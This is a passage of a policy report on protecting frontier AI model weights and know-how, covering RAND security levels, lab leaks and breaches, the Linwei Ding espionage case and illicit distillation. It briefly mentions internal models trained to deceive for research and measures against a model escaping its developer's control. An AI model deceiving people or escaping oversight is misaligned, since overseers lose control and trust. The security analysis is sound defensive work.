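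The other reason is that weights are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and any of them can remember it and take it elsewhere, along with other know-how. Developers take much of their training data from public sources, so they could not keep that data secret. But hardly anyone needs to read the file of weights itself, even at a company where everybody uses the model.

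The weights of a model with a trillion parameters fit on a portable drive. They take up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, or two terabytes at two bytes. Copying a terabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little more than two hours. Running the model takes more equipment. Even the one-terabyte version would need at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal could rent that many, and a government could easily afford them.

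Some models that AI companies keep for their own use may be more dangerous to lose than the versions customers use. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on laboratory security, describes several kinds. Some have no safeguards, so that researchers can test what the model can do without them. Others have extra training in a dangerous subject, to show how far a malicious user could push the model. Still others are trained to behave badly, for example by deceiving people, so that researchers can study the behaviour. A thief who stole any of these would have much less work to do before misusing it. The essay adds that companies may never formally test some internal versions for dangerous capabilities, in which case nothing would trigger stronger security for them.

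### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level for each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or pick targets opportunistically |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
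| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

The institutions in the last two rows are mainly the intelligence services of powerful states. RAND defines the higher security levels more cautiously. It says that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

The study also lists 38 ways to steal the weights, in nine categories. Four categories, containing 15 of the 38, are ordinary computer security problems: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them. The other five cover weaknesses specific to AI systems, unusual access to data or networks, physical access to the machines, suppliers, and people an attacker can recruit or pressure. A company could therefore have excellent software security and still lose its weights through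 a supplier or a bribed employee.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, to judge how feasible each method was. It combined their opinions into rough scores from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic security. The experts largely agreed about ordinary computer security and the weaker attackers but disagreed much more about what states can do, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers that matter most to SL4 and SL5. Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones, so a company that prepares only for criminals would still be vulnerable to them.

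Each score is for a single operation, but a determined attacker will try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. But most of the methods achieve only one step towards the weights. An attacker who must complete five steps in a row, with a 50% chance at each, succeeds about 3% of the time. Bunn and Mueller reached such different estimates of the likelihood of nuclear terrorism partly because of the same arithmetic.

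States can afford many attempts to steal model weights. According to RAND, the US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 to $800 million a year. States also keep tools ready from earlier operations, so the next attack costs them far less than it would an attacker starting from nothing.

Companies cannot yet buy protection against such attackers. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier AI companies does not reach SL5. The Task Force is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, and has about 50 participants from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and national security. It wants American laboratories to have the option, in the coming years, of switching to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

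The first revision of an SL5 standard, from 2026, mainly covers the parts that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings, ordering hardware and developing the organisation. The standard's drafters want this work to start now so that SL5 remains possible by 2028 or 2029. They also acknowledge that some requirements imitate government capabilities, and that private companies may need government help to meet them.

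Even if the work finishes on time, a company that waits until it has a dangerous model before deciding on SL5 will have to protect that model for up to six months with whatever security it already has. The SL5 Task Force itself expects that, without a change of course, AI will begin to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

### How secure the laboratories are

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would mean they can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders but not a capable state. This is one analyst's judgement, and outsiders cannot check it because publishing the details of a company's defences would help attackers.

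A single security level also hides differences within a company. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic described a rule that lets only approved programs run on certain machines, which is one of RAND's measures for SL4. It also described limits on how much data can leave its network, but it enforces them through the network, and SL4 specifies hardware limits. But several of the company's mistakes in the spring of 2026, described below, did not involve sophisticated attackers. A company with some SL4 measures may still fall short of SL3 elsewhere, and a thief will look for the weakest part.

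The companies have committed to more security as their models become more dangerous, but mostly in general terms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires additional safeguards once OpenAI expects a model to reach the level it calls "Critical", even if the company never releases the model. Most such policies do not require extra security for internal models. However, the framework is vague about the extra measures and their timing. Anthropic has published a roadmap with security goals for roughly the next year, which also shows how far the company is from meeting them.

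The essay proposes that companies start with their riskiest internal models and protect those against at least the attackers in the SL4 row. This would cost less than protecting everything, and they could find out what their staff will tolerate before extending the rules to everyone.

Staff tolerance seriously limits how tightly an AI company can secure its model weights. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, points out in his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that employees already complain about fairly ordinary measures such as company phones. If a company restricts access to its weights, fewer people can contribute to the work, and if it divides up information about its methods, fewer can spot a mistake. The leading companies were then only months apart, so no company could accept, on its own, a measure that halved the speed of its research or drove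 researchers to a competitor. Brundage adds that weak security may not even hurt a company, since the public may never learn about a theft.

### Leaks and breaches since 2023

Model weights can leak without a break-in. In the best-known case, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in early 2023, and in March somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed another leak, which he blamed on an employee of an early customer. RAND counts these as one case, "and arguably two", of a model among the most capable of its time leaking irreversibly. In both cases the developer had given the weights to people outside the company and depended on them all to keep the file private.

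The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is compatible with RAND's count if "theft" covers only intruders, and not authorised recipients who leak the weights. The distinction matters to a company deciding whom to trust, but not to someone who wants to misuse the model, because they can run it either way.

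AI companies have also lost control of confidential information other than model weights, through both hacking and accidents. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026 an error in Anthropic's website management system revealed information about a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, before the company was ready to announce it. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

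The most worrying incident at Anthropic came in April, when an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The group used access that Anthropic had given to a contractor, and reached the model on the same day that the company launched Project Glasswing, which made it available to a limited group of organisations. Nobody has reported that the unauthorised group obtained the model's weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut off the group's access, which it could not have done if the group had taken a copy. But while that access lasted, the group could use a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of what it could do.

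Hackers breached Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, twice in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. The second came through an outside cloud provider, and a person familiar with it said it involved tens of thousands of files. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that investigators attributed the first breach to a well-known criminal group that was after money.

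*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the company's notice, reports that the criminals wanted the digital keys that give access to AI services, which they could resell while the owners paid the bills. They were apparently not looking for models, but the article says the data they reached included unfinished model weights. It connects the wider loss of customer data with the second intrusion, whereas Claims Journal connects the unfinished models with the first. None of these reports names a frontier developer among the victims. The models were probably customers' own adaptations of open-weight models, so their loss may have harmed the customers considerably but done very little to spread dangerous capabilities.

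In the newsletter issue *AI #192*, thezvi reports that security testers got into Anthropic's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, through weaknesses in other companies' products. He adds that OpenAI also relies on Slack. The report is second-hand, but the break-in it describes resembles the 2023 breach at OpenAI. A messaging system should not contain model weights, but it may well contain discussions of how to train them, or passwords that help an intruder get closer to the weights.

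Most of these incidents went through another organisation: a research partner, a customer, a contractor, a cloud provider or a software supplier. A company can tighten its own rules quickly, but it has much less control over the rules of other organisations. If it serves its models from rented data centres, it has to trust some of those organisations.

### What the lack of known thefts shows

The public would learn that an intruder had stolen a model's weights only if the developer noticed and disclosed the theft, or if the thief revealed it. Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer has to notice the intrusion or the unusual traffic. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

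If developers noticed half of all thefts and disclosed half of those, the public would learn of one in four. The chance that three thefts all stayed unknown would then be 42%, but for ten thefts it would be only about 6%. If the public learned of just one in ten, even ten thefts would have a 35% chance of all staying unknown. Nobody knows the real proportions, but the example suggests that the lack of known cases is decent evidence against frequent theft and poor evidence against a few thefts.

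Whether a theft becomes known also depends on who the thief is. Someone who wanted fame, a ransom or a buyer would have to reveal what he had. The LLaMA leak became known because somebody posted the weights, and in cases of stolen Soviet uranium, police mostly caught people who were still looking for buyers. An intelligence service, however, could use a stolen model for years without telling anyone.

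A more reassuring explanation for the small number of thefts is that few people have tried hard. Until recently, a would-be thief could get much of what he wanted by paying for access or waiting a few months for a comparable open-weight model, and a stolen model soon became outdated. If so, the record is weak evidence of how well the defences work. The explanation would also become less reassuring as developers hold back more of their strongest models, because many people could then get them only by theft.

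On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at the companies' model weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded to Reuters.

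Complete answers would be more informative than the list of public incidents, because they would include failed attempts. If many serious attempts had all failed early, that would suggest the defences work. If a company reported no attempts, it would be hard to tell whether nobody had tried or the company had failed to notice. A company also has reasons to say little to a member of Congress, since an admission could frighten investors and a detailed account could help the next attacker.

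### Whether weights can be protected from a state

Brundage uses the half-joking term "security doomers" for people who think that nobody can stop a capable state from stealing AI systems, or that stopping one would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees but thinks their view is reasonable. An attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose among many ways in. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's closely guarded enrichment plant at Natanz with Stuxnet, a computer attack that reportedly cost about $1 billion.

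Extreme security may also destroy the research it is meant to protect. Frontier American AI companies depend on many foreign researchers, so they cannot require everyone to hold a security clearance. Their researchers also need to talk to each other and try things quickly, more than people who maintain a decades-old weapon design do.

In reply, Brundage proposes protecting much less. He expects companies to lose many of their methods, because an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are too large to pass on this way. Writing out a trillion numbers at one a second would take about 32,000 years (Brundage says hundreds of thousands, which is too high), so a thief has to move a large file out of a data centre, and the owner can make that difficult. Brundage would also apply the strictest rules only to the few models that justify them.

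He imagines a data centre that works like a vault. Weights could leave only if several people approved the transfer. Equipment at both ends of every cable would let through only certain kinds of data, up to a daily limit, and anything unusual would trigger an investigation. Guards would watch anyone who came near the chips. Customers and most researchers could still send questions and receive answers, because they do not need the weights themselves. Some of these measures would also help if a model tried to escape its developer's control.

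A daily limit on volume alone protects a model with few users far better than a popular one. If a million customers each receive a thousand words a day, the answers add up to about 6 gigabytes, and a terabyte of weights hidden in a similar amount of traffic would take more than five months to get out. With 100 million customers, it would take less than two days, so the owner would have to rely more on checking what the traffic contains. This supports the case for starting with internal models, because only the company's staff use them and the limit could be very low.

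Brundage gives two examples of successful security: governments have protected nuclear weapons from terrorists while keeping them ready for use, and the organisations behind secure internet connections protect secret digital keys that would be worth billions to a thief. Neither closely resembles a frontier model. A warhead is always ready but almost never used, and a key is so small that its owner can lock it in a single device. Model weights have to be in constant use on many processors, often in several buildings. The examples show that something can be kept secure while in regular use, but not that this is possible at the scale of a frontier model.

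The technology for doing it at scale is also unfinished. Brundage's main hope is confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even while processing it. He wrote that the versions then available could not handle production-size models and that nobody had tested them enough against serious attackers. *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's tasks and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Both were still on its list of things to develop in 2026.

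Brundage's standard for success is that stealing a model should cost much more than recreating it. This standard works against a rival who could train a similar model, but less well against a government that cannot buy enough chips. Such a government may be unable to recreate the model at any price, and would then pay almost anything to steal it. The required level of protection also rises with the cost of training. If a model costs $1 billion to train, an operation as expensive as Stuxnet could be a reasonable investment, especially if the thief can reuse the tools.

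The two sides disagree less about the models of the next few years than their labels suggest. Brundage himself wrote that companies' gradual security improvements would not stop the most capable states from stealing the very powerful systems he expected soon. The SL5 drafters are aiming for 2028 or 2029. Before then, a state probably has a good chance of stealing a model if it makes the theft a top priority and accepts the risk of discovery. Whether that remains true in the 2030s depends on unproven hardware and on whether companies will accept the inconvenience of stricter security.

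Governments could shorten the wait by paying for research that benefits every company and by sharing intelligence about attackers. *AI Security Priorities* argues that no single company can handle the threats from states. Some of its authors work for, or own shares in, a company that sells security assessments to AI laboratories, so they could profit from several of its recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with that in mind. The argument is also plausible on its own, since no company can match the budget of an intelligence service.

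The same experts ranked a national deterrence strategy above every technical measure. Under such a strategy, a government would announce in advance how it would respond if another state stole or sabotaged important AI systems. This could discourage a state that expects to be caught, but it would do little about a theft that the developer never notices. Deterrence therefore still depends on companies detecting when someone has copied their weights.

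## Staff who take AI know-how with them

A developer could keep every copy of its weights safe and still leak much of its know-how, because the people who trained the model can leave and work elsewhere. A. Q. Khan learned about centrifuges while working for Urenco's Dutch subcontractor. The closest AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied internal files while setting up a company in China.

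### Files, secrets and skill

People who leave an AI company take with them the general skill they gained there and whatever they remember of its secrets, and some also take files. An employer can sue over a secret whether it was taken in a file or remembered, but the law mostly lets engineers use their general skill wherever they like. In practice, a company is much more likely to win a case about files, because downloads leave a record.

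Even proof that someone took files is not enough to win a trade secret case. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Reverses $40 Million Trade Secret Verdict* explains that US federal law treats information as a trade secret only if it is valuable because other people do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. That case involved suppliers to the chip industry, but the same law covers AI developers. In 2018 three senior engineers left Comet Technologies for an American competitor, XP Power, allegedly with thousands of confidential documents. A jury found that XP had misappropriated three of five alleged secrets and awarded Comet $40 million, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the verdict.

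In July 2026 an appeals court threw out the verdict. According to The National Law Review's *A $40 Million Jury Instruction Error Sends Trade Secret Dispute Back* (2026), the trial judge had told jurors that XP had to prove the information was readily available, but federal law required Comet to prove that it was not. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether a competitor could have worked some of it out from public sources or by taking products apart.

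An AI developer would face a similar argument, because researchers publish so much that a method may be partly secret and partly public. Delay would also be a problem, since the Comet case is going back for a new trial eight years after the engineers left, and few unpublished AI methods from eight years ago would still be worth a lawsuit.

The Comet engineers went to another American company. Moves like theirs are probably much more common in AI than moves to China, and Ding had worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019. Such moves don't take know-how out of the country, but each one may give another company a version of the same secret, and a thief can then target the company that guards it worst.

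### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to NDTV Profit. At Google he had access to confidential information about the data centres where the company trains large models. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

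Sources differ on how much the former Google engineer took. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, gives about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. The 105 are probably documents rather than pages, because Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) describes jurors working through over 100 documents, which could easily add up to 2,000 pages.

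The secrets concerned infrastructure: the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The Justice Department's list includes no model weights, so nobody could have used these secrets to run a Google model. They would have helped someone build a supercomputer for training models, provided that person also had the chips and the engineers.

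Around June 2022, weeks after his first uploads, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of an early-stage Chinese company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* names the company as Rongshu and says he joined its investor meetings from about December. In 2023 he founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology to develop systems for training large models. A Zhisuan document from that November mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

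He did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear to be at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. The authorities arrested him in March 2024.

It is unclear whether anyone else received the files. Ding's lawyer told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". Zhisuan did develop a software platform to help train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Ding could have contributed to such a platform using only what he had learned in four years at Google, and taking that knowledge would have been much harder to prosecute than taking the files.

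His lawyers also argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents. The jury rejected the argument, but wide access is still a problem for employers. Engineers need such documents to do their jobs, and the more of them who have access, the harder it is to protect the contents or persuade a court that they were secret.

### The convictions, the sentence and the sanctions

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

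On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the accused knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai and promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But he applied in late 2023, and the judge asked what he had known or intended while copying the files, between May 2022 and April 2023.

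The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay Google's losses of more than $189,000. NDTV Profit reports an additional fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

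The judge's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. In August he thought the evidence showed it was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Perhaps the copying was systematic but the plans for using the files were feeble.

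Each theft count carried up to ten years, but the recommended range for Ding was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low. Other engineers have received both longer and shorter sentences. Peter Kim, who took secrets from the chip company Broadcom and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up, pleaded guilty and got eight months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Another engineer, Gong, got nearly four years. He had told Chinese talent programmes that the chips he wanted to develop had military uses, according to the department. A sentence of under a year seems a weak deterrent for someone who hopes to run his own AI company.

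On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, the venture firm MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus funds and a company that one of the funds owns. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The government first used the law behind these sanctions in February, against a Russian and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

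The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing and says nobody contacted it before the announcement. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

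The sanctions may hurt a venture firm that wants American investors, but they cannot retrieve any knowledge that Zhisuan already has. The law also covers little of the flow of expertise. MiraclePlus's founder, Lu Qi, was a senior executive at Microsoft before the Chinese search company Baidu recruited him in 2017 to run its AI work. Nobody has accused him of taking secrets. He presumably brought years of experience to China that could not be fully written down, and he was free to do so.

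The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts against Ding, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

Most of Ding's files described hardware, which falls outside RAND's definition of algorithmic insights. Some insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, but others take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

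Unlike weights, an insight may exist in code, slides, messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. The study found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, so a company cannot assume its best ideas are too large to steal.

The researchers list 44 ways to obtain insights, using the same nine categories as RAND's earlier study of weights.

| Category | Methods | Example |
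|---|---|---|
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | Eavesdropping |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| People | 7 | Drawing out secrets in conversation |
| Weaknesses specific to AI | 5 | An internal coding assistant that reveals restricted work |
| Suppliers | 4 | A vendor with access to information |
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Attacks on software that nobody has updated |
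| Misusing credentials | 3 | Use of exposed passwords |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Obtaining secret material that a security protocol relies on |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a less secure copy |

Six of the 44 methods are new. They include approaching former employees, drawing out secrets in conversation, and several kinds of watching and listening, all of which work because people can pass on an insight in words. The 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about the human methods, although the categories of physical access and unusual access to data each contain more methods. They also judged it feasible for even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to exploit a former employee.

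A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which RAND uses to illustrate the value of algorithmic ideas, reported spending only $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one model. That figure excluded earlier research, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A small group without those resources would get more from a cheap technique for improving a published model, or from selling the stolen method to a larger company.

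### How long an insight stays valuable

An insight loses its value when other people discover it, when someone publishes it, or when a better method replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years. They do not estimate an average, but the trends they cite allow a rough calculation of how much time an insight saves.

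Algorithmic progress has roughly tripled the effectiveness of a given amount of computing each year, while frontier developers have increased the computing they use for training about fivefold a year. Together, these increase effective computing about 15-fold a year. A stolen method that halves the computing needed for training would save a competitor about three months if its effective computing is growing at the frontier's pace. It would save nearly eight months if the competitor cannot get more chips and depends on better algorithms alone.

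| Saving in training cost | Time saved if chips and algorithms both improve | Time saved if only algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3 months | 8 months |
| Nine tenths | 10 months | 25 months |

These figures assume that past trends continue and that the thief can use the method immediately. They suggest that a single method rarely saves a well-supplied competitor more than a few months, but that a collection of methods could save a company short of chips a year or two. A Chinese developer cut off from the best chips therefore has more to gain from American know-how than an American competitor does.

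The time a secret saves is also different from how long it stays secret. A method that saves three months could stay secret for three years, and its owner would benefit throughout. A broad idea such as the transformer keeps its value longest but is hard to keep secret, since many people need it for their work and it is quick to explain. Detailed engineering knowledge is harder to pass on, though it may become useless when the company replaces its hardware. Ding's files were more than three years old when Chhabria sentenced him, and some probably described equipment that Google had since improved.

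If most insights stay valuable for months rather than years, the courts are too slow to protect them. So a company has to prevent the leak, and its options depend largely on what its staff will accept.

### Restricting what staff can do

RAND's five security levels for insights correspond to its levels for weights, and each should stop the same class of attacker as its counterpart. But the levels for insights require much more of employees.

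| Level | Main additions that affect staff |
|---|---|
| 1 | Little beyond ordinary computer security |
| 2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; security training; formal exit procedures |
| 3 | Screening of new employees; monitoring for unusual behaviour; no personal devices for AI research; separate compartments of information |
| 4 | Strict rules on foreign travel; a duty to report relationships; review of publications; checks on leaving secure areas |
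| 5 | Security clearances or similar checks; no remote work on insights; travel restrictions; living quarters on site |

The experts agreed on the basic measures and on dividing up information, but they were split on the strictest measures. Neither side denied the threat, or that strong security would be expensive and disruptive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it. People from intelligence mostly thought advanced physical protection was essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the money.

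The harm to research is clearest at level 5, where nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so a company that protects its methods this way could find fewer new ones. Because insights go out of date quickly, a lasting slowdown could hurt the company more than an occasional leak. It would also lose recruits, since a researcher who can choose between employers is unlikely to pick the one with compulsory housing.

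Ding's case supports the less disruptive measures. He moved files from Google's network to a personal account for about a year, and level 3 controls on data leaving the company are meant to catch such transfers. Level 4 travel rules might have interrupted his trips to China, but he was already hiding his absences, and he could have spoken to investors by video. Neither measure would stop someone who remembers a method. Only limiting what each person learns would do that, and it slows research the most.

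Restrictions also become much weaker when someone resigns. A company can control an employee's travel but has little say over a former employee's, and California, home to several leading AI companies, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A paid six-month break between jobs might burden the researcher less while a short-lived insight loses much of its value, but in California the company would need the researcher's continued consent. Grants may have helped to keep unpaid Soviet weapons scientists at home, but an AI researcher can usually find a competitor willing to match any salary.

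Restricting staff by nationality instead, as some people favor, would have excluded Ding, but also a great many researchers who have stolen nothing. If one foreign researcher in a thousand were a thief, a company that rejected them all would lose 999 honest people for each thief it kept out, and many of those people would take their skill to a competitor or a foreign government. The restriction also wouldn't stop a citizen from selling secrets.

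The China Initiative, a programme of the first Trump administration, is an example of the harm broad suspicion can do. Under it, US prosecutors brought a series of cases against American academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed, according to The Wire China. Rights groups criticised the programme, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. The issue came up again at Ding's trial, where his lawyers claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. The judge rejected the claim (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*).

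For most insights, then, only the measures up to level 3 seem worthwhile. A few may justify harsher ones, especially methods that would stay valuable for years or make dangerous capabilities cheap. The company would have to recognise these insights before they spread through its code and staff, which is difficult. Google's researchers, for example, published the transformer in 2017, apparently before the company saw how valuable it would become.

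## Copying models through their outputs, and smuggling AI chips

A competitor can also learn from a model without hiring anyone who built it, by sending the model questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. The competitor still needs chips to train and run the new model, and the United States restricts exports of its most advanced chips to China. Neither distillation nor chip smuggling requires a break-in, because the people involved can open accounts and place orders like other customers.

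### How one model learns from another

A language model writes one token at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and keeps its answers. It then trains a second model, the student, to make those answers more probable. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training reduces this quantity:

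loss = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Here p is the probability the student gives to each token, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. A token the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, and one it gave a 90% chance adds only 0.1. Training adjusts the student's weights a little at a time to lower the total. After enough examples, the student also tends to answer similar new prompts much as the teacher would.

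A developer distilling its own model can see the teacher's probabilities for all tokens, including those it did not choose. If the teacher gave two tokens nearly equal probabilities, the student can learn that from one example. A customer usually sees only the finished text, so a student trained on it needs more examples to learn the same thing. Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

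Unlike stolen weights, the student is not a copy of the teacher, and it can have a different size and architecture. It learns mainly what is in the teacher's answers to the questions asked, so answers about programming may teach it little about chemistry. It also has to be a competent language model before it can benefit much, so a developer normally starts with a model already trained on a very large amount of text.

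Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* notes that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models to offer customers smaller, cheaper versions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic uses the term illicit distillation for covert, large-scale campaigns to extract a model's capabilities and reproduce them in another model without permission.

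Distilling a model without permission is not clearly a crime. When Anthropic first accused three Chinese companies of it in February 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that the companies had allegedly violated corporate law, but the statement it quoted mentioned only Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. In June Anthropic asked Congress to penalise Chinese laboratories responsible for distillation, which suggests it did not think existing law was enough.

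American companies have done similar things. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. Anthropic itself faces lawsuits from music publishers who say it trained Claude on song lyrics it had copied without a licence. One suit covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026).

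Anthropic says its use of the lyrics was fair use, so it can hardly argue that training on someone else's work without permission is always theft. It can still object to customers who open false accounts and break a contract.

### The American advisory

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks, according to Lawfare. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns".

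Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the most detailed official accusation on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

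Many of the requests allegedly went through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that provide access to American models where the developers do not offer it. The agencies also said the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their engineers. A reseller hides the final customer from the developer, much as Khan's front companies hid the final buyer from European manufacturers.

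The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than that it ordered or paid for them. Anthropic had publicly accused three of the six companies in February, so a government following the news would at least have known of the allegations by then.

Some details are hard to accept as written. The agencies say DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1 to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates still would not fit. Moonshot allegedly distilled GPT-oss-20b, among other models, but OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to download, so Moonshot needed no false account to use it.

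These mistakes suggest that the agencies assembled the lists carelessly, so the claim that one particular model was trained on another deserves less confidence than the claim that large-scale distillation took place. The mistakes do not show that the main accusation is wrong.

### Anthropic's figures for Alibaba and others

Anthropic has published the most figures on this kind of copying. In a letter dated 10 June 2026, it told two senators that operators connected with Alibaba had opened nearly 25,000 false accounts and held over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company. Reuters reported the letter in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

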